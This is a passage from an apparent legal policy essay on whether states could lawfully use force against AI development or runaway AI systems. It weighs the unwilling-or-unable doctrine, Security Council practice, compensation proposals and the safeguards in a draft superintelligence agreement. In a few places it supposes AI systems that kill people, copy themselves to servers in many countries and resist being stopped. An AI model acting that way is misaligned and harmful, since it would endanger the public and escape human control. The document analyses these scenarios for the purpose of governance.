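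The victim state would next have to apply the unwilling-or-unable test to a developer. It would treat the company, or perhaps the system itself, as the non-state actor, and the developer's government as the host state. But a government that can cut off a data center's electricity is able to stop what runs there, and with thousands dead it would have strong reason to be willing. The test might fit better if the system had copied itself to servers in dozens of countries, though most of those host states could deal with their own servers once warned.

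A harder dispute would arise if the two governments disagreed about the danger. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, told the Security Council in September 2026 that rapid progress in AI was no reason to pause, according to Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). A frightened government could cite that remark as proof that the United States was unwilling to act, but it would be weak evidence, because a country can oppose a general pause and still shut down a system that is killing people.

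There is a ready-made theory for cases like this. Aragón Cardiel, Davis and Macherel, in *Modern Self-Defense*, argue that a state could use force against a threat that is not military if five conditions hold:

- The Security Council has failed to act.
- The potential scale and effects match those of an armed attack.
- The state where the threat originates is unwilling or unable to eliminate it.
- That state has a specific obligation to the threatened state to eliminate it.
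- The force is necessary and proportionate, and the threat meets a requirement of immediacy.

An AI system causing mass deaths might satisfy most of these conditions. The fourth is the obstacle, because governments have not accepted a general treaty duty to shut down dangerous AI for another country's benefit. The theory also goes beyond existing law. Aragón Cardiel and colleagues concede that non-military threats are not armed attacks as the term is conventionally understood.

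Rivals might not believe that a runaway company was acting on its own anyway. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The writers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power. A government that thinks this way would see an American company's runaway system as an American attack, or as an excuse for one.

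The developer's government might also ask for help. If it consented to a foreign operation against servers on its territory, the operation would not require a new theory of self-defense.

### New words for AI

After 2001, officials used phrases that made wider claims of self-defense sound like applications of familiar law. *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles* (Kgomosotho, 2025), a policy note for a commission that the Dutch government launched, compares those phrases with the new vocabulary of military AI. It lists "expanded imminence" and the "unwilling or unable" doctrine among the terms that counterterrorism policies introduced to reshape the law on force. Armed drones then led to others, such as "global battlefield".

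Some of these terms are older than Kgomosotho suggests. The note also includes "anticipatory self-defence", which lawyers were debating long before 2001, and "unable or unwilling" goes back to the *Caroline* affair. Officials mostly revived old phrases and applied them more broadly. They could do the same for AI with "last window of opportunity", which Israel has already used about Iran's nuclear program.

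Kgomosotho's main AI example is "unintended engagements", the US Defense Department's term for attacks by autonomous weapons on people or objects that commanders did not mean to hit. The department wants to minimize these attacks. Kgomosotho objects that the law of war already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, so a promise to minimize them turns a ban into a matter of degree. The objection is fair when an unintended engagement is also an indiscriminate attack, but an honest targeting mistake is not always one.

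This vocabulary concerns how states fight, so it cannot by itself widen the right to start a war. It could still matter if a government's autonomous system struck another country by accident, because that government might call the strike an "unintended engagement" and deny that it had attacked anyone.

The note also points out that many states rejected the counterterrorism terms that came into use after September 11. Kgomosotho wants governments to examine each AI term as openly as they have debated "meaningful human control", a civil society phrase that became central to UN talks on autonomous weapons. Open debate would make it harder to mistake a state's silence for agreement. But governments kept using the counterterrorism terms after others had rejected them, so they may also keep using an AI term even if scrutiny limits its legal weight.

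Donald Trump dislikes the word "AI" and has already proposed a new term, "super intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statements both governments published after their summit that September. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while Beijing called it an "AI Dialogue". However, Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the two presidents had agreed on Trump's term.

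Using the word "superintelligence" loosely is mostly branding, but it creates a legal problem. Article XII uses the word for a danger so great that it could justify bombing. If American documents use it for every chatbot, a hostile government can quote them as an admission that the United States is building what Article XII describes.

### Secrecy, silence and scholarship

States can build a new custom only on acts that other states know about. Tsagourias (2023), in *Digitalization and its Systemic Impact on the Use of Force Regime*, expects most uses of force by digital means to be covert. Evidence of them may surface years later or not at all. Governments also avoid saying publicly whether they consider such operations lawful, so there is little *opinio juris* to find.

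Tsagourias's argument applies directly to sabotage, the most likely form of attack on a rival's AI project. If China corrupted an American training run and said nothing, other governments would have no legal claim to accept or reject. The United States might also keep quiet, to hide its losses or its own sabotage of Chinese projects. Sabotage could continue this way for years and become normal without becoming lawful. The argument applies less to a missile strike on a data center, which nobody could hide for long.

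He concedes that custom can sometimes develop quickly, and that digital technology might help by producing a lot of data about what states do. But lawyers would still have to interpret the data, and a rule that forms quickly may lock in temporary conditions and obstruct later changes. This is a real danger with AI, because a rule based on the size of a data center, for example, could become useless once developers needed fewer chips to build the same system.

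Machines could also make it harder to tell what a state believes. If an automatic defense system decides that an attack is under way and strikes back, Tsagourias asks whether its decision counts as the state's practice and legal opinion. The government would supply the missing opinion if it publicly defended the strike afterward, but its statement would be weaker evidence if it merely deferred to the machine without understanding the reasons for the decision.

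A legal adviser looking for an established doctrine of self-defense against AI development would find very little scholarship to cite. Roscini (2026), in *The Role of AI in Determining Necessity and Proportionality*, observes that legal writing on military AI has mainly covered its use during armed conflict and has said little about decisions to resort to force. Grimal and Pollard are an exception. Scholars could begin to fill this gap quickly after a disaster, though Deeks's article on the unwilling-or-unable test appeared more than ten years after September 11.

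In *To what extent, comparatively, might changes in international law constrain the use*, written for Britain's defense ministry, Green (2023) forecast that states were unlikely to create significant new law on military power before 2040. He expected the law to change mainly through new interpretations of existing rules. He thought the ban on force would survive and predicted that powerful states would claim more permissive readings in their own regions.

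Green's forecast leaves room for a similar change in an AI emergency, because the change after 2001 also came largely through new readings of an old text. He was writing in 2023 about autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and outer space, and did not consider a sudden emergency over superintelligence. His expectation of competing regional readings is more troubling for anyone who hopes that states would agree.

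### How agreement could come quickly

An understanding between the United States and China would speed legal change more than anything else. At a summit in September 2026, Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs but that some experts considered such steps important. A working channel could give each government early evidence of a runaway system and get both used to dealing with such cases together.

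If the two countries then announced that any state could use force, as a last resort, against a project to build superintelligence, many governments would hesitate to object because they depend on one or both of them. The 1963 declaration on outer space is a partial precedent, since it rested on American and Soviet practice, but other countries gave up little by accepting it. A right to bomb AI projects would threaten every country that hoped to have one, and Brazil or India might well ask why the two leaders in AI should police everybody else.

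If the United States and China agreed, a new right of self-defense could also be unnecessary, because the Security Council could authorize force under Chapter VII unless Russia, Britain or France vetoed it. The two governments would need to rely on self-defense only after a veto or if they chose not to ask the Council.

A visible disaster would help to overcome such resistance. Governments are already much more worried about AI than they were. The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of 194 statements in the General Assembly's 2026 debate mentioned it, up from five in 2022. Governments may also have a source of shared evidence. In November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that the UN's independent scientific panel gives all countries "the same evidence to work from", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails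 for AI* (2026). In 2001 the evidence came from the United States, the country that had been attacked. If an independent panel traced a catastrophe to a particular AI system and warned that the system was still running, a government that objected to stopping it would look reckless.

A government that believed recent forecasts of AI progress could argue that it had no time for years of diplomacy. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Nextgov/FCW reported that month in *'I was seriously wrong'* that Sentinel, another forecasting group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

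The same dates make an orderly change in the law less likely. Even Scharf counted fourteen years between September 11 and a settled rule. An AI emergency would allow far less time, so states would have to agree almost at once, and they would start much further apart than they were about al-Qaeda.

The forecasts are also an uncertain basis for claiming that danger is imminent. Before the November update, even the AI Futures author who expected automated researchers soonest gave only a 50% chance that they would arrive before 2029. Forecasts that change this much in one update can be revised back. An estimate of when AI will reach a given ability also does not show that anyone will use it to attack.

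### Disputed evidence, divided states and the Security Council

The first argument against a fast change is that evidence could be hard to obtain and interpret. Computers in a data center can train a medical model one month and a weapon the next, and the company that owns them holds most of the records. OpenAI took 54 days to discover what its own agent had done in Australia, so a foreign intelligence agency could easily miss such an event or misread it. The US-Chinese channel may not solve this problem. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, wanted each government to be able to alert the other quickly if one of its models caused serious trouble. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without agreed thresholds, each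 government would judge for itself what was serious.

States also disagree about what the danger is. In 2001 almost every government thought that flying airliners into buildings was a crime, whatever it thought of American policy. Governments have no similar agreement about training a very capable model, which some see as reckless and others as the main hope for their economies. Many want access to the technology more than they want its development stopped.

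The Security Council's record suggests that its members would have trouble agreeing even on a description of the problem. The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under Britain's presidency, and its second in December 2024, under that of the United States, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea convened another in September 2025, where Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, said that "superintelligence is on the horizon" (UK government, *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*). He also said the only way forward was "resilience", according to the United Nations.

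On September 23, 2026, France convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI systems, including the possible loss of human control. It argued that the subject falls within the Council's responsibilities because AI makes dangerous biological, chemical and cyber expertise easier to obtain. France also urged governments to write common rules through the United Nations. Kratsios replied for the United States that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls, and Britain stressed safety and transparency from AI companies.

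None of the remarks by the five permanent members that Xinhua reported concerned self-defense or force. They could still discuss either after a catastrophe, since nobody at the Council was discussing an invasion of Afghanistan in August 2001. But by then the Council had condemned terrorism, imposed sanctions on the Taliban and demanded that it give up bin Laden, whereas it has no comparable body of decisions on AI.

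Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Security Council must find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression before it can use its Chapter VII powers. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* reports that Council members have done little to work out when an AI risk would qualify. They also lack regular access to technical experts, and the permanent members do not agree enough to create a dedicated body on AI. The report recommends adapting existing tools, such as briefings and expert panels. That is sensible for ordinary years, but it would give the Council little to rely on in the first week of an emergency.

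### Acting first and being tolerated

A state could attack an AI project without waiting for the law to change, then see whether anyone punished it. Other governments might be relieved within hours, especially if the attack stopped a system that had already killed people. But the law would change only if the attacker claimed a right that it was willing to let others use, and states in general accepted that claim as law. NATO's governments avoided making such a claim over Kosovo, and no new right followed.

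This kind of tolerance seems much more likely than a new rule in the runaway-system case. Suppose China destroyed an abandoned server farm in a third country to stop an AI system that was disabling hospitals around the world. Most governments might say nothing, and some would privately thank China. Few would want to sign a statement that China was entitled to bomb any data center it considered out of control.

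Mere tolerance lets states excuse one operation and still condemn the next under the ban on force, which remains in place. The attacker bears more of the risk because it cannot know in advance how other states will judge it. That uncertainty may discourage weak claims, but it could also discourage a state from stopping a real catastrophe.

Repeated tolerance of such force is harder to contain. Writing for the Center for International Policy, Khachatryan warned that American uses of force would not remain "the exclusive property of the United States" because China, Russia, India and regional powers were watching. Tsagourias describes how a powerful state can act as it likes and then compel others to accept its conduct as law. The states best able to do this are also building the most advanced AI systems. They could bomb a weaker country's data center, call the strike a necessary response to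 a unique danger, and keep training their own models.

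## Proposed limits on an expanded right of self-defense

Most proposals for limiting the wider right of self-defense have come from scholars and from governments that fear becoming targets. Some would place greater burdens on states that use force or make force harder to justify, while others would prevent a single operation from establishing a general rule.

### Compensation for the host state

A right of self-defense against an armed group does not explain why an innocent host state must accept an attack on its territory. In *The Unable or Unwilling Doctrine*, Blum and Goldberg (2022) instead justify entering that territory by necessity. Necessity here is a separate plea in the law of state responsibility, for a state that can protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril" only by breaching an obligation.

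The proposed duty to pay compensation comes from American private law. A shipowner may keep a ship tied to someone else's dock during a storm but must pay for any damage to the dock. Similarly, a state that attacks a group in a country unable to stop that group would owe the country compensation for all the damage except harm to the group and the equipment it was using.

Suppose an air strike does $10 million of damage to the group's camp and weapons, and $30 million to a bridge, nearby homes and the people in them. The attacker owes $30 million, and perhaps something more for crossing the border, if the host was unable to stop the group, but nothing if the host was unwilling. Blum and Goldberg define unwillingness narrowly, as something close to deliberate indifference, so a government that held back for fear of unrest could still claim compensation. They think the United States owed Pakistan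 compensation for damage in the bin Laden raid even if Pakistan's government knew he was there, though not if it sympathized with his war.

Most international lawyers think a justified act creates no duty to pay. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility allow for the possibility of compensation. A bigger obstacle is that the articles bar a state from pleading necessity if it seriously impairs another state's essential interests or violates a peremptory norm, and bombing a country may do both. Blum and Goldberg acknowledge this problem and assume, for the sake of argument, that some version of the unwilling-or-unable test is valid.

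If this compensation rule had applied after 2001, it might have helped bereaved families, but it would probably have prevented few strikes. Blum and Goldberg consider the objection that rich states would treat compensation as a fee for permission to strike. They answer that the payments are too small, compared with security and diplomatic concerns, to affect most decisions. This is convincing, but it means the payments would deter only strikes of marginal value. States would also have disputed how much they owed, since American and independent counts of civilians killed by drones differed severalfold.

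The rule is harder to apply when the target is a data center. A group might secretly rent servers that make up 1 percent of the value of a $2 billion facility, and the victim state might destroy the whole building. That state would owe $1.98 billion if only the rented servers count as the group's equipment, but nothing for the facility if the whole building counts. The rule fits a rival state's AI project even less well, because the attacking state would call the project itself the threat and refuse to pay for it.

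It is also unclear whether a host state that is willing but unable to stop the threat may fight back against an intervention. Blum and Goldberg compare the host to a property owner, who should not resist someone who enters out of necessity. Ohlin, in *Disentangling the Unwilling or Unable Standard for Foreign Intervention*, raises the possibility that the victim state has a right to intervene and the blameless host has a right to respond. The law would then allow both to fight, which would be very dangerous if the host had nuclear weapons.

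### Dropping "unable" from the test

Terranova would protect weak countries more directly by allowing force only where the host country is unwilling to stop an armed group. She expects armed groups to acquire AI weapons more easily than poor countries can acquire defenses against them. Under the present test, nearly all those countries would count as unable to stop the groups and lose their protection against foreign force.

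In her main example, terrorists in one of the world's least developed countries send a swarm of semi-autonomous drones to attack crowds abroad. The victim state would first have to offer the host state technical or military help. The host could refuse some kinds, such as foreign ground troops, and accept others. It would count as unwilling only if it neither dealt with the threat itself nor accepted help that could reasonably be expected to work.

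This can leave victims exposed, because the group may launch more drones before the two governments agree, and a country whose state has collapsed may have nobody who can consent. Terranova partly addresses this by letting the victim go further without approval if it finds, after a joint effort, that the help the host accepted is not enough. But this brings back much of the "unable" test, because the victim again judges whether the host's efforts have failed. The victim would still have a duty to try cooperation first, which would have required the United States to approach Pakistan before the bin Laden raid and Assad's government before bombing Syria.

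Her proposal would do little to help a country whose AI project frightens others. Such a country can usually stop the project but does not want to, so its critics would call it unwilling.

If governments keep the word "unable", Terranova wants a victim state to show in its Article 51 letter that it is better able than the host state to stop the group. The victim state would compare the two countries' resources and their records against earlier threats. This requirement might discourage futile strikes, but a strong military power could nearly always meet it and would still make the final decision itself. The United States could easily have shown greater ability than Syria in 2014, yet Islamic State survived years of foreign bombing.

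Her other two recommendations are meant to prevent attacks. She proposes a group of supplier countries to control exports of AI hardware and software that could serve as weapons, like the existing groups for nuclear and missile technology. She also wants states to invest in defenses such as radar, nets and jamming, which poorer countries could adopt later. She admits that Russia and China might not join the export group and that members of such groups sometimes ignore the rules. States also cannot use export licenses to recall a model already published online. Both measures are still worth trying, because reducing the number of successful attacks would also reduce claims of self-defense.

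### Reports, evidence and protest

Article 51 already requires states to report to the Security Council, but their letters are often short and hard to find. Mexico wants the Council to share every report with all UN members and examine the reports more seriously. Dawood Ahmed, whom Blum and Goldberg cite, would make the attacking state explain to the Council why it considers the host state unwilling or unable.

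A duty to state evidence might have let other governments question the American claim about the Khorasan Group immediately in 2014, instead of waiting for officials to play it down. But requiring more detail does not always restrain a government. The State Department's long opinion on the 2026 war with Iran came too late to have that effect.

Reform also needs support from states that benefit from the present practice. Mexico's proposal for a debate has been blocked, and Mexico says the dispute has kept the UN committee on the Charter from adopting a complete report for three years in a row.

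Evidence about AI would be harder to publish. If a government believed a rival was close to superintelligence, publishing its evidence might expose a spy inside the company building it, or technical details that would help others build the same system. The government could instead show the evidence to a few independent experts, if it was willing to wait for their opinion.

Governments can protest promptly against claims they oppose, but a standing objection takes less work, since Lewis and colleagues note that no state could answer every legal claim that others make. Mexico has in effect made a standing objection by rejecting in advance both the unwilling-or-unable test and preventive force, so its silence about a later letter is hard to read as consent. Other states could now declare that AI development alone never justifies force. That would probably be easier than protesting during an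 emergency, when many governments might be relieved that somebody had acted.

### Time limits and "no precedent" declarations

Another possible limit is a deadline after which a state must stop or obtain new approval. Article 51 sets a similar limit by allowing self-defense only until the Security Council takes the necessary measures, but a permanent member can veto those measures. The American authorization of September 2001 had no end date, and the 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution did not stop the boat strikes. A deadline therefore needs somebody other than the attacking government to decide whether it applies.

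A time limit would do little to restrain a missile strike on a data center, which would be over long before any deadline. It would matter more for what might follow, such as a blockade or an occupation to stop the owners from rebuilding.

A state can also declare that its operation sets no precedent, as NATO's governments in effect did over Kosovo and as the Security Council did in its piracy resolutions. This makes it harder for a new custom to form, because the state disclaims a general right that others might also claim. Such a declaration would not have suited the United States in 2001, which wanted a right it could use again. Nor does it stop other states from citing the operation politically, as Vladimir Putin did with NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia when he invaded Ukraine.

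A declaration that an act sets no precedent would suit a runaway AI system better than other AI emergencies. A government could destroy the servers, explain the danger and ask other states to tolerate this one act. If it bombed a rival's AI project instead, a promise not to treat the attack as a precedent would do little to reassure the rival.

### The safeguards in the draft superintelligence agreement

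Scher and colleagues put five safeguards into Article XII of their draft. The table compares each with a statement or procedure from after 2001.

| Safeguard in Article XII | Comparable statement or procedure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Force is a last resort, outside emergencies | Israel wrote in June 2025 that diplomacy with Iran had failed | It had attacked two days before scheduled talks between Iran and the United States |
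| The attacker publishes its purpose and targets | The United States told the Security Council in October 2001 that it aimed to prevent and deter attacks | It reserved the right to act against other groups and states |
| The attacker states when it will stop | Trump declared an official end to the fighting with Iran in June 2025 | The State Department later described the ceasefire as a pause in the same conflict |
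| Regime change may not be the real purpose | The American letter of October 2001 gave prevention as the aim | The Taliban lost power by the end of that year |
| A council reviews the action afterward | States report self-defense to the Security Council | The Council left some reports undiscussed and seldom ruled on the legal claim |

The public statement is the clearest improvement. An attacker would have to name the specific assets it was targeting, so it could not reserve a right to act against unnamed states. But the attacker may delay the statement until "security permits", which could be long after covert sabotage.

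Member states would also have better evidence than governments usually had after 2001. Inspectors could enter a suspected site in a member country within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. However, each inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own site. The purpose of a training run would be the hardest fact to prove, but under Article II of the draft, unauthorized training above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A government that detected such training would therefore not have to show what it was for.

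The last-resort rule depends on having time to try alternatives to force. Scher and colleagues set deadlines of hours and days for settling disputes, hoping that states will wait for a ruling before they attack. They concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its own security.

The ban on regime change applies only when stopping superintelligence is a pretext, but an attacker could sincerely believe that the current government would rebuild the project and that only a new one would be safe. The temptation to replace the government may be stronger with AI than with a terrorist camp, because the researchers would still know how to build the system after the chips were gone. Article XII prohibits permanent occupation, but a temporary one could last for years.

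Article XII also directs attackers to limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", but does not mention compensation. Blum and Goldberg's rule would be a useful addition, at least for bystanders.

### Who decides that the threat has ended

Under Article XII, an attack must end once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has stopped, once the chips have verifiably been surrendered or destroyed, or once the attacking state decides that the threat has abated. The version published by If Anyone Builds It has the same three alternatives, but it uses two abbreviations for the agency that decides, probably by mistake.

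If the attacker were the United States or China, it could veto a certification by the coalition's technical body. The Executive Council acts only by consensus, so the attacker could probably also block a finding that its operation was unnecessary or disproportionate. The draft does not require a member to abstain when the council reviews that member's own attack. A smaller state would have no veto and could face sanctions or lose its AI hardware. The review would restrain the weaker members most, much as the Security Council veto protects the permanent members.

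After 2001, the attacking state usually decided for itself whether a threat continued, as the United States did before the bin Laden raid. The end of an AI threat would be easier to judge in one respect, because inspectors can count destroyed chips but not every member of a terrorist network. But copies of a model might survive elsewhere, and a suspicious attacker could always cite that possibility. Even after declaring the threat over, it could start another operation based on new evidence.

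Scher and colleagues mention an alternative that would make bombing less necessary. The United States and China could install switches in each other's chip clusters that would let either country permanently shut down the other's clusters. Each would still have to trust the other not to use the switches for military or commercial advantage.

### Whether limits legitimize force

Critics of a wider right of self-defense have reason to fear that detailed limits will make force look lawful. Scholars cited Deeks's article as evidence for the unwilling-or-unable test, but ten years after its publication, Blum and Goldberg wrote that it was still unknown whether the governments endorsing the test had accepted conditions like her six factors. Those governments benefited from a respectable doctrine without committing themselves to its limits.

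A government can easily loosen limits it sets for itself. In 2013 the Obama administration issued guidelines that allowed strikes on terrorism suspects outside active battlefields only if the target was "high-value", the threat was imminent and capture was not possible. According to press reports that Blum and Goldberg cite, Trump later allowed strikes on lower-level militants, and Biden then tightened the rules again.

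The objection is weaker for strikes on armed groups, because governments carried out such strikes long before scholars proposed conditions for them, and the conditions later helped critics of the boat strikes. It is stronger for force against AI development, because no government has publicly claimed a right to use such force. A lawyer looking for authority could quote Article XII's claim about self-defense and leave out the safeguards.

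Scher and colleagues say that similar agreements often leave the threat of force implicit. They made it explicit because they think clear consequences deter violations and because doing so let them add rules against misuse. This argument is reasonable for states that join, but the agreement could bind those states without referring to Article 51. Against outsiders, the United States and China could seek Security Council authorization, at the risk of a veto. Scher and colleagues would probably not accept that risk, since they compare even one superintelligence built outside the agreement to "a mass thermonuclear exchange".
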